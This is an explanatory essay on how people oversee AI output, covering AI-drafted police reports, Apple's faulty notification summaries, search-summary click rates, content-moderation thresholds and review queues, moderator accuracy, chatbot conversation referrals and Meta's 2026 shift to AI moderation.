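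The log records whether an officer used AI, but not what the AI wrote. The comparison with ordinary drafts is also weaker than it looks, because officers write those drafts themselves. In Axon's favour, the body-camera recording usually survives, so an auditor can compare a signed report with it and count the errors that remain. But without the original draft, the auditor can't tell how many errors the officer corrected, so the department can't measure what share of the AI's errors officers catch.

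Departments in California no longer have that choice, since a state law has required them to keep the first AI draft since January 2026.

### Summaries that nobody signs

Doctors, social workers and police officers can at least compare a summary with their own memory of the event, but someone reading a summary of a news alert or web search usually has no such memory. Nobody approves the text before they see it, either. They can only open the original, ignore the summary or switch the feature off.

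In late 2024, Apple introduced AI summaries of phone notifications, which condensed several alerts from the same app into a line or two. That December, a summary of three BBC News alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, so a reader had little reason to doubt the one about Mangione.

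The false claim appeared under the BBC's name, although the BBC had not written it and could not correct it. The BBC complained to Apple. More errors followed in January, including a claim, made before the final was played, that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship. Readers could open the app to see the real headlines, but notifications are designed so that people can learn what has happened without opening anything.

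Apple first promised to make it clearer when a notification was a summary. Later in January 2025 it suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps. It also italicised the remaining summaries and made it easier to turn them off for individual apps from the lock screen. News summaries returned in September 2025 with the iPhone's iOS 26 update. Users now had to opt in, and Apple warned that summarising could change the meaning of a headline. People who read the warning know that an error is possible, but they still have to open the alert to find out whether a given summary contains one.

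Search summaries make checking easier because they usually link to their sources. In July 2025 the Pew Research Center published an analysis of browsing by 900 American adults who had agreed to share their data. They made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

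People were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a page with a summary (26%, compared with 16% for pages without one). Google disputed Pew's methods. The comparison was not an experiment, and the searches that produced summaries were different from the rest. Many were full questions, which a sentence or two can often answer, so the questions people asked may partly explain why they clicked on fewer ordinary results. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, and it means people very rarely used the links that would have let them check the summary.

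Leaving a link unopened isn't always a failure of oversight. Someone settling a minor argument about a film may reasonably accept a small chance of error to save a minute, but it's worth taking that minute to check whether two medicines are safe to take together. We can't tell from Pew's overall figure whether people opened the sources more often for questions like that.

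## Sorting AI flags for human review

Someone reading a search summary can choose whether to open its sources, but moderators on a large social media platform have much less choice about what they check. They can't read every post, so software picks out the ones they see, and they can correct only the mistakes it makes on those posts.

### From a score to a place in the queue

Suppose a platform's model scores posts for hate speech from 0 to 1. The platform sets its software to remove posts that score above 0.95, leave up those below 0.60 and put the rest in the review queue.

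A score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that 95% of posts with that score break the rule. To learn the real share, the platform needs people to judge a sample of them, preferably in every language its users write in.

The software then ranks the queue. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explained that the company no longer simply took reported posts in order of arrival. According to Meta, Facebook's owner, moderators had previously spent most of their time on user reports, often on posts that were minor or clearly acceptable. The ranking now uses severity and speed of spread as well as the score, so a death threat that scores 0.65 and is spreading quickly can come before an insult that scores 0.90 but has hardly any readers. New posts keep arriving, so a post near the bottom may never reach a moderator.

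Outsiders rarely learn whether a person was involved in a moderation decision. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) estimated this for Bluesky, a smaller social network, from how quickly labels appeared. Labels that appeared on many posts within seconds were probably automatic, while those that took hours or days probably involved people. This evidence is indirect, since a late label could also come from software rescanning old posts.

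### How moving a threshold changes the workload

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 5,000 break the rules. A model catches 80% of those 5,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000. It therefore raises 13,950 flags, of which 4,000 (29%) are correct and 9,950 are false. At 30 seconds per flag, moderators need about 116 hours to review them all.

There are 199 acceptable posts for every one that breaks the rules, so wrongly flagging 1% of the acceptable posts produces about two false flags for every violation.

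The platform can change the workload by moving the threshold at which the model flags a post. The table compares the example with two other thresholds. At the higher one, the model catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 0.2% of acceptable posts. At the lower one, it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable posts.

| Threshold for a flag | Violations flagged | Acceptable posts flagged | Flags that are right | Reviewer-hours | Violations no moderator sees |
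|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Higher | 3,000 | 1,990 | 60% | 42 | 2,000 |
| As in the example | 4,000 | 9,950 | 29% | 116 | 1,000 |
| Lower | 4,500 | 29,850 | 13% | 286 | 500 |

Moving from the higher threshold to the example's adds about four and a half minutes of review per extra violation found. Moving from the example's threshold to the lower one adds about 20 minutes per extra violation.

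An upper threshold for automatic removal saves time, but it also removes some acceptable posts. Suppose the software removes the 2,500 highest-scoring posts without review, and 96% of those removals are correct. This saves 21 reviewer-hours but removes 100 acceptable posts. Reviewers also find fewer violations in the remaining queue, about one in every seven posts instead of two, because the software has already removed most of the obvious ones.

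*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs multiplied by the review time each one needs can't exceed the time reviewers have. If the platform in the example has only 80 reviewer-hours for its 13,950 flags, moderators can either leave 4,350 posts unreviewed or spend 21 seconds on each post instead of 30.

The platform could also raise the threshold until the staff can review every flagged post. This would eliminate the backlog of 4,350 posts, which managers can see, but more violations would fall below the threshold, where managers can't see them.

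### Hate speech on Twitter

Real posts can be much harder to sort than those in the example. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues studied public tweets from one day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of them, with three people judging each tweet. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful, which amounted to about 225,000 hateful tweets that day. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

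The researchers then tested whether AI could have found the hateful tweets. No score threshold kept both false alarms and misses low. Among the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets, 38% were merely offensive, meaning they contained abuse or swearing but did not attack a protected group. The models also confused tweets that quoted hate speech with tweets that expressed it. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, caught a large share of the hateful tweets but also flagged many that were not hateful.

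The models were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top-scoring 3.2%. In a million tweets with the average rate of hate speech, moderators would have to review 32,000 to find about 1,450 hateful ones. Fewer than 5% of those reviewed would be hateful, compared with 29% violations in the earlier example. That is too inaccurate for automatic removal, but moderators would find far more hateful tweets than in a random selection of the same size.

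Tonneau and colleagues simulated a review pipeline based on this ranking. The software gave each tweet a priority:

priority = hate score × log(1 + early engagement)

Early engagement is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. The logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from dominating the queue. Three moderators independently reviewed each selected tweet, each working at 100 tweets per hour.

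The researchers estimated existing staffing from the moderator numbers the company reported in 2023, assuming that 31% of these moderators dealt with hate speech. In the simulation, these moderators prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across the six languages with reported numbers. They made a meaningful difference in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

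The next table shows how many moderator positions it would take to do better in all eight languages, and what they would cost. A position means one moderator working eight hours every day of the year, and the costs are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Positions | Share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
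| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 100 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 200 | 4,442 | 2.8% |

Preventing engagement with hateful tweets is cheaper because about 11% of them received 80% of the engagement, while two-thirds received none in the first ten minutes. With three reviewers per tweet, preventing 80% of engagement would cost 1.3% of revenue for English alone and about $21 million a year for German. The German figure is less than half the €50 million maximum fine under German law at the time.

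Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, rather than because of technical limits. Their simulation supports the claim that more moderators would help, but its cost estimates are less certain. It assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they review and act before more people see it, although the study's trained annotators agreed only moderately. The estimates include wages but not management, training or equipment. However, platforms probably use fewer than three reviewers for most posts, which would lower the cost.

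The simulation also uses the same ten minutes of engagement to rank the tweets and measure success. The software can rank tweets by that engagement only after it has happened, so the result depends on later engagement following the same pattern.

Using the formula is also a choice about whom to protect, because a tweet with no early engagement gets a priority of zero, however hateful it is. That makes sense for reducing the number of people who see hate speech, but a threat against one person can do serious harm even if nobody else reads it. A platform that ranks by reach needs another way to find these threats, such as reports from the people targeted.

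### Accepting only the confident labels

TikTok uses two thresholds to decide which videos people need to label. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels about 200,000 videos a day for problems such as clickbait and sexually suggestive content.

For problems with clear definitions, such as clickbait, the software accepts the model's label if the estimated probability of a problem is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. A person labels the videos in between. If the person and the model agree, their label stands; otherwise, a second person labels the video and the majority decides. More subjective problems, such as sexually suggestive content, normally require two people, and the model replaces one of them.

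The TikTok team considered replacing more of the people with models, but a second or third model often gave the same label as the first. A majority vote is useful only if the voters make different mistakes. For the same reason, a reviewer who copies the AI's answer adds little as a check.

The system reduced human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions. The team aimed to keep the labels at least as good as those from people alone. That is a modest standard, since human labelling of sexually suggestive content scored 0.73 on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

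These labels alone don't lead TikTok to remove a video or show it to fewer people. The company uses them to estimate how common each problem is and to train separate models that enforce the rules, which have their own review and appeals. A wrong label therefore does less immediate harm than a wrong removal. But if the labelling model makes the same mistake confidently and often, the enforcement models may learn it.

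Chen and colleagues at TikTok tested their most advanced labelling model on sexually suggestive content and found signs that its error rate varies by language. Among the five largest language groups, the one with the weakest results had a false-positive rate of 13.2%, compared with 8.6% overall. Staff recheck a sample of the automatically accepted labels, at the same rate as they recheck human labels. The team wants a broader audit for bias before it lets the model decide more cases alone.

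### Letting people choose the cases for the model

A threshold relies on the model's own output to identify which cases need human review. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, proposed that people decide this in advance, an approach called *conditional delegation*. People look for the kinds of case in which the model is reliable and let it act alone only on those. Moderators or another model handle the rest.

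In their experiment, about 180 online workers each wrote at least ten rules for a model that detected abusive comments. A rule let the model report a comment if it contained a certain word and the model judged it abusive. One productive rule for Wikipedia comments used the word "you". A simple keyword filter would report every comment containing it, but the model was good at telling a personal attack from an ordinary use of the word.

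The researchers tested the rules on Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and on Reddit comments, which did not. On both sites, a larger share of the reported comments were abusive when the model was used with the workers' rules than when it was used alone. About 60 other workers wrote simple keyword filters without access to the model. The combination of model and rules also beat these filters on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, because the model was too weak there.

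The Reddit results also show that high scores can mislead. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, only 58% of the model's reports were correct even when it was limited to comments scoring at least 0.93. The researchers had tried a version of the model in a Reddit community, and the moderators asked them to switch it off because of the false alarms.

People can misjudge a model's strengths too. Workers who saw a list of the words that most often influenced the model wrote rules for Reddit that performed slightly worse overall, possibly because the list encouraged them to choose a common swear word that also appears in harmless Reddit comments. The workers were not moderators and spent only about ten minutes on the task. Experienced moderators might write better rules, but they would still have to update them as users' language changed.

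### The case for sorting, and the mistakes it hides

The argument for sorting is that moderators have limited time and prevent more harm by spending it on doubtful, serious or fast-spreading posts than on random ones. In the example of a million posts, moderators would see 4,000 violations in 116 hours of reviewing flags, but only about 70 if they spent that time reading 13,950 random posts.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, found similar benefits at Pinterest, though their system looks for low-quality posts rather than rule-breaking ones. Simple models decide the easy cases. A more capable model then scores the doubtful posts, passes the low-scoring ones and sends the others to people. It passed 42% of the doubtful posts without human review, up from 20% under the previous system, and human reviewers' productivity rose by 26%. Results arrived the same day instead of the next.

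The main objection is that the model's confident mistakes never reach a person. A model may not recognize a new slang term for an ethnic group and may give hateful posts containing it very low scores. Moderators see those posts only if users report them, which people who enjoy such posts are unlikely to do, so even moderators who judge every post in their queue correctly would miss them. Facebook (2019) acknowledged that people sometimes see harmful posts mainly because nobody detected or reported them, rather than because it removed them too slowly.

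The model may also fail to learn from these mistakes. Platforms train their models on moderators' decisions, but moderators mostly judge posts that a model has already flagged. Gao and colleagues tested several ways of retraining their model on past decisions. If the lower-scoring half of posts had skipped review, the model retrained mainly on its known errors would have missed 72% of low-quality posts, compared with 16% for the model retrained on a random selection of past cases.

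Defenders of sorting reply that a platform can find its software's high-confidence mistakes by auditing random samples of the posts the software handled alone. Pinterest does this, and Gao and colleagues used the audits to estimate that their new system misses about 13% of the low-quality posts among the doubtful ones.

Moderators can audit automatic removals quickly. In the example with 2,500 removals and 100 mistakes, a random sample of 500 would contain about 20 mistakes and take about four hours to review. Finding missed violations takes far longer because only 1,000 of the 986,050 unflagged posts broke the rules. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would contain about one violation, so moderators would need to read almost 100,000 to find 100. This would take about 820 hours, seven times as long as reviewing all the flags.

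Published accuracy figures often cover only the cheaper kind of audit, which checks content the system flagged. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025, and that TikTok had confirmed 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions as correct. Neither figure measures how many violations TikTok missed.

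*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to estimate the misses. Pinterest measures *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to posts that break a given rule. Each day its software draws a sample in which widely viewed and suspicious-looking posts are more likely to appear. The calculation then corrects for this, so a post that was ten times as likely to enter the sample as another with the same number of views counts for a tenth as much. Compared with choosing posts by views alone, this raised the share of violations in the samples by six to 11 times without biasing the estimate.

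A language model labels most of the sample, and people check a random part of it. Without that check, tiny error rates could badly distort the estimate. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the other views, about half of its flags will be false. The results correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a platform that relied on reports alone could misjudge how common violations are.

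The method is weakest for the mistakes most relevant to the objection. Posts that the scoring model rates as harmless rarely enter the sample unless they have many views, so a few unlucky draws can distort the estimate. If the labelling model also fails to recognise the new slang, only the human check can reveal the problem. Dobi and colleagues limit this risk by keeping the labelling model separate from the models that enforce the rules, but separate models can still make the same mistakes.

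## Whether moderators correct the AI's mistakes

Once a flagged post reaches a moderator, the moderator still has to recognise whether the flag is wrong, often within seconds.

Suppose someone quotes an insult about immigrants and adds, "Nobody should talk like this." A model flags the post as hate speech. A hurried moderator may see the insult, miss the last sentence and confirm the flag. A more careful one may read the whole post and still confirm the flag, because they think the rule bans the insult even in a quotation. Or the last sentence may be sarcastic, and only someone who knows the person's other posts could tell. More time would help the hurried moderator. A disagreement about quotations calls for a clearer rule, and recognising sarcasm may require more information than the screen shows.

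### What moderators see and how employers score them

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, gave 25 professional Snapchat moderators a simple review screen with a post, a notice that it had been reported as potentially harmful, and buttons for "violation" and "no violation". Some versions also showed the rule the post might have broken. Other review tools add the model's score or a suggested decision. The moderators spent an average of 18 seconds on each post, with individual averages ranging from under seven seconds to 45.

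In 2019 The Verge described how Facebook scored moderators who worked for a contractor, Cognizant, in Phoenix. Each moderator made about 1,500 decisions a week, and auditors checked 50 or 60 of them against a target of 95% accuracy. In a sample of 55, three mistakes would put a moderator below the target, at 94.5%.

One moderator complained that accuracy was "only judged by agreement" with an auditor, so allowing an obvious advertisement for cocaine counted as correct if the auditor allowed it too. A moderator who thinks a flag is wrong therefore also has to guess what the auditor will think.

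Moderators can also face extra scrutiny when they disagree with the model, as happens for some videos in TikTok's labelling system. A moderator who wrongly agrees with the model is therefore less likely to hear about the mistake.

According to Calabrese and colleagues, platforms treat the decisions of professional moderators as the correct answers. If a platform also uses those decisions to measure its model, a wrong flag that a moderator confirms counts as correct for both the model and the moderator.

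### Flags on Wikipedia

Wikipedia shows how flags affect everyday moderation. Its volunteers review recent edits and *revert*, or undo, those they consider damaging. On many language editions, a model scores each edit, and volunteers can choose to see a coloured mark beside edits that score above certain thresholds.

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, compared edits just above and just below the thresholds for marking an edit "maybe damaging" or "likely damaging" on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. Edits on either side of a threshold are almost equally likely to be damaging, so a jump in reverts there is probably due to the mark. On English Wikipedia, they estimated that volunteers reverted about 6% of edits just below the "maybe damaging" threshold and 17% of those just above it. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the share rose from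 about 25% to 47%.

Some of this increase must come from attention, since a volunteer can't revert an edit without looking at it. The mark may also make volunteers more willing to revert the edits they look at. The study can't separate these effects, but it measured how often a third person undid the revert, which suggests that the revert was a mistake. For edits by unregistered users, the share of reverts that were undone fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from about 3.1% to 2.8%. If volunteers had simply obeyed the marks, it would probably have risen. This is only modestly reassuring, because the third person may have seen the same mark, and people may not bother to restore a stranger's good edit.

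The marks also counteracted a human bias. Among unmarked edits with similar scores near the "likely damaging" threshold, volunteers reverted about 34% of those by unregistered users but only 16% of those by registered users. Among marked edits, the shares were 50% and 45%. Volunteers had apparently been giving registered users the benefit of the doubt, and the marks drew attention to bad edits they would otherwise have let through. The pattern was different for profile pages, another sign of experience. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, a mark increased reverts much more for registered users without a profile page than for those with one.

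### Right and wrong explanations

An explanation attached to a flag may help a moderator see a problem, or lead them to see one that isn't there. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested this with 2,400 American online workers, who were not professional moderators. The workers rated how hateful 100 tweets were, from 1 to 5. Some saw only the tweets, while others also saw explanations from GPT-3, an early language model. The researchers had told GPT-3 to argue that a tweet was hateful or that it wasn't, regardless of whether it was.

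| Tweets | No explanation | Argument that the tweet is hateful | Argument that it is not | Both arguments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled not hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Labelled hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

Wrong explanations moved the average rating by 0.4 to 0.5 points in the wrong direction. When workers saw both arguments side by side, the shift almost disappeared.

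Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified if most of the three raters who saw an explanation reached a different verdict from the three people who had judged it without one. The 20% figure is less convincing because people often disagree about hate speech anyway, and the study did not have a second group judge the tweets without explanations to show how many verdicts would have changed by chance.

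Showing both arguments also had a drawback. GPT-3's more detailed pairs of arguments averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them didn't scroll to the end. Some may have read only the first argument, which was always the one for calling the tweet hateful.

The Snapchat moderators were harder to mislead. Each judged 2,400 posts, a third of them without any explanation. For another third, the screen showed the general rule that the post had supposedly broken. For the rest, it highlighted the relevant words and labelled them, for example as the target of an insult or as a dehumanising comparison. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately made some of the explanations wrong. For example, one post quoted an insult to women and then told the speaker to shut up. The correct explanation marked "Shut up" as a sign that the post's author disagreed with the insult, and the false one left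 that label out.

Highlighting saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. In a queue of 13,950 flags, this would save about five hours. Showing the general rule saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even when an acceptable post came with a false explanation.

Nine in ten posts broke the rules, so a moderator who pressed "violation" every time would have scored 90%. The real moderators scored between 73% and 92% without explanations. The separate result for acceptable posts is therefore more important than the overall scores, though it doesn't rule out a small effect. Online workers supplied the "correct" answers, and the professional moderators may sometimes have had better judgement.

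Professional experience may not explain why the professionals resisted bad advice and the amateurs didn't, because the experiments also differed in other ways. GPT-3 wrote persuasive prose, while the Snapchat screen mostly highlighted words in the post. The Snapchat moderators also made a yes-or-no decision and were told to judge the post rather than the explanation. Highlighting may be safer because it directs moderators' attention back to the post. But several moderators said they still had to read the whole post for context, which limits how much time highlighting can save.

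More detailed advice doesn't necessarily help people recognise when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting AI advice that was correct 75% of the time. Participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice, but also 28% of the right advice. Because right advice was three times as common, about two-thirds of their rejections were mistakes.

With one version of the interface, people rejected 44% of wrong advice and 32% of right advice, and with another they rejected 35% and 23%. Their sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell wrong advice from right, was low with both versions, at about 0.3 and 0.4. The main difference between the versions was how much people trusted the AI.

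### Disputes between customers and businesses

Some moderators have to decide which of two people to believe. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used real disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review site similar to Yelp. In a typical case, a customer complains about a bakery's prices and the bakery replies that the review is unfair. Fifty people, most of them long-standing users of such sites rather than professional moderators, each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the business to strong support for the customer. Half the participants also saw suggestions labelled as coming from AI.

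In most disputes, the researchers had altered one side's statement, for example by adding a threat, an offer of compensation or a claim that the platform's rules supported it. Without suggestions, five of the ten kinds of alteration significantly increased support for the business. The effects were small to moderate (0.24 to 0.46 standard deviations of the differences between paired versions). Even a threat from the customer tended to help the business. One participant thought customers couldn't enforce their threats and were just being emotional, whereas a threat from a business sounded "normal or official".

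Suggestions weakened most of these biases. In disputes with a threat, the share of judgements in favour of the customer was 12.1 percentage points higher in the group that saw suggestions. But in disputes where one side cited the platform's rules, the share in favour of the business was 8.3 points higher. People who saw suggestions were also swayed by links to supposed sources, even though the links led nowhere. One participant assumed the AI had verified them.

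Li and colleagues, not an AI, wrote the suggestions, basing them on the majority verdicts and best reasons of Dianping's users. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to fairly sound advice that they believe comes from AI, but not whether they would have caught bad advice. It's also debatable whether every shift was a bias, since an offer of compensation may be a good reason to think better of a business.

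### Softening hateful text to protect moderators

Reading abuse all day can contribute to burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and an exhausted moderator is less likely to notice a wrong flag. Before the moderator reads a text, the experimental tool *HateBuffer* covers the name of the group under attack and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones written by a language model. In one comment, Korea's "downfall" became its "embarrassing moment". The moderator can click to see the original words.

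*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool with 80 people in South Korea, only 11 of whom had ever moderated an online community. Each person reviewed 100 news comments, half of them hateful, and decided which to delete.

| Version of the comments | Correct decisions | Hateful comments deleted | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original text | 79% | 62% | 18.1 |
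| Target hidden | 75% | 54% | 18.1 |
| Wording softened | 80% | 67% | 26.1 |
| Both, with the originals available | 79% | 71% | 25.2 |

The differences in accuracy and in the share of hateful comments deleted could easily be due to chance, but the extra time was not. In the time it took to review 100 original comments, people using the full tool would have reviewed only about 72.

The tool did not measurably protect people's mood either. On a scale from −24 to +24, the average mood score fell from 12 to 2 among those who read the original text, and from about 10 to 0 among those with the full tool. Fatigue increased in every group. Yet three-quarters of the people who saw only softened wording said it had protected their mental well-being, and some said it kept them from absorbing the commenters' prejudices. A single session can't show whether such a benefit would build up over months of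 work.

Softening could also affect moderators' decisions. People who saw altered comments rated the hateful ones as less severe, about 3.6 out of 5 instead of 3.9. This makes little difference if the only choice is to keep or delete a comment, but a platform that bases penalties on severity would need moderators to judge the author's original words.

### When reviewers disagree or lack context

Calabrese and colleagues asked the Snapchat moderators what made them unsure in their regular work. The moderators mentioned slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and a lack of cultural context, which are all problems that rereading the post wouldn't solve.

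The speech in Pakistan's parliament about hanging public officials is a good example. According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), human reviewers looked at only two of the 45 automated reports, and only the second reviewer thought the video broke the rule against inciting violence. The decision doesn't explain their reasoning, but both had evidently noticed the remark about hanging.

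Meta's internal guidance made an exception for threats in news reports, although the public version of the rule did not yet mention it. The second reviewer may have overlooked the exception or thought that it didn't apply. Meta told the Board that its internal experts judged the speech to be political rhetoric rather than a literal threat only after the case was escalated to them. They consider context in more detail than ordinary reviewers do, and noted that the outlet had posted ten minutes of the speech, had no ties to the politician and had no history of inciting violence. Just watching the video would take far longer than the 18 seconds that Snapchat's moderators spent on a written post.

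The video stayed up in the meantime because the outlet's account was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives certain accounts an extra review. An ordinary user might have lost the post as soon as the second reviewer decided against it.

The disagreement in this case at least showed that something was unclear. In an earlier case about a news post on the Taliban, two reviewers agreed that the post broke Meta's rules, but the Oversight Board found that it did not. The Board took their agreement as a sign that reviewers didn't properly understand the exception for reporting. A system that scores moderators by agreement would have marked both as correct.

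In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to his Google account, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse. A human reviewer, not knowing about the nurse's request, upheld the flag. Google closed the account and reported the father, and the police opened an investigation.

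The New York Times reported the case in August 2022. By then the police had examined the father's data and concluded that no crime had taken place, but Google still refused to restore the account. The company said that paediatricians had trained its reviewers to look for rashes and similar problems, and that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in these photos. It also objected to a family video in the account.

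Google's reviewers had therefore apparently considered a medical explanation. The evidence for it was in the family's messages with the doctor's office, not in the photos. Routinely reading such messages would be intrusive, but Google could have asked the father for them before closing the account. Its refusal after the police investigation is harder to excuse, because the missing context was available by then.

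### Flagged chatbot conversations

AI developers have to make similar decisions about private conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when its systems detect a ChatGPT user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the user. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may contact the police. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

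The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that this process had flagged a Canadian user who described gun violence to ChatGPT in June 2025. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to alert the police. OpenAI decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat, and banned the account without alerting the police. The user later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police and said it would now refer the same account.

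The staff had noticed the danger signs but disagreed about how much evidence they should have before calling the police. They couldn't see much of the user's life outside the chat. Requiring less evidence will catch more real threats, but it will also send the police to more people who were writing fiction or venting their anger.

OpenAI has published little that would help outsiders judge how well the process works. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that it gave no baseline for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that it gave no breakdown either. To assess the reviewers, outsiders would need to know how many flagged conversations they read, how many they dismissed and how often later events proved them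 wrong. Rijo reports that OpenAI will begin publishing regular reports in early 2027.

Staffing may be a more basic problem. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of messages and can't keep up. Other people review ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, according to leaked documents reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026). So even if a person has read a conversation, it may not have been their job to decide whether anyone was in danger.

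Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also contacted the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals within six weeks, one over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive, and finds no published threshold for either.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced plans to let ChatGPT end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence. ChatGPT could do this before any reviewer had read the chat.

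## Replacing human reviewers with AI and keeping people for appeals

OpenAI's reviewers read only the conversations its software picks out, but they still make the decision. Meta is removing human reviewers from much of its routine moderation on Facebook and Instagram, and plans to keep them for appeals over disabled accounts and a few other important decisions.

### The case for removing people from routine review

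Routine human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Moderators often spend only seconds on a post, and two of them can reach opposite conclusions, as Meta's did about the speech in Pakistan's parliament. A model doesn't get tired, and it will usually treat two identical posts alike. But this consistency means that a model's mistake can affect every post of the same kind, rather than the single post affected by a moderator's lapse. A company that discovers such a mistake can still correct it once, instead of retraining thousands of people.

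Another argument for AI is that it can cover more languages. In the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, Twitter's moderators made almost no difference to hate speech in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese because there were so few of them. Meta (2026) announced that its newest systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. If violence breaks out in a country, Meta can run more copies of a model that day, but it can't hire and train hundreds of people who speak the language that quickly. However, a model that works in a language may still make more mistakes in it than in English.

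AI can also act before many people have seen a post, and it can combine clues that a reviewer might dismiss. In an example from Meta, someone logged into an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each change looked harmless to a person, but the software detected an attempted takeover.

Finally, AI review can spare moderators the harm of looking at graphic material. In the *HateBuffer* experiment, softening abusive comments did not measurably protect people's mood, so having people read fewer of them may work better. EFF, a longtime critic of automated moderation, calls this protection for moderators the technology's primary benefit, but notes that the people who train the models face similar material.

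### Meta's changes in 2026

In March, Meta announced that it would introduce AI systems "over the next few years", each only after it had consistently outperformed the existing method. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, and their mistake rate was more than 60% lower. Meta would also rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these have included Accenture. People would still "play a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

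The change has been faster than that timetable suggests. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had taken over about half of human review requests by June. For some kinds of violation, Meta aimed to automate at least 90% by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that insiders expected Meta to save billions of dollars and thought its main aim was to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denied this and said it wanted better moderation.

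Some Meta employees think the company is moving too quickly. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that one told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. In November, others described "skeleton teams" to the Guardian, some of which had lost half their staff. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their complaints that the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes fixed. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and learned that they no longer existed. These employees can see failures that outsiders can't, but a handful of interviews isn't enough to establish how common the failures are.

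Counts of account takedowns are also hard to interpret. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The count depends on how many people report their cases to the group, and it doesn't show whether a language model made the decisions or how many were wrong.

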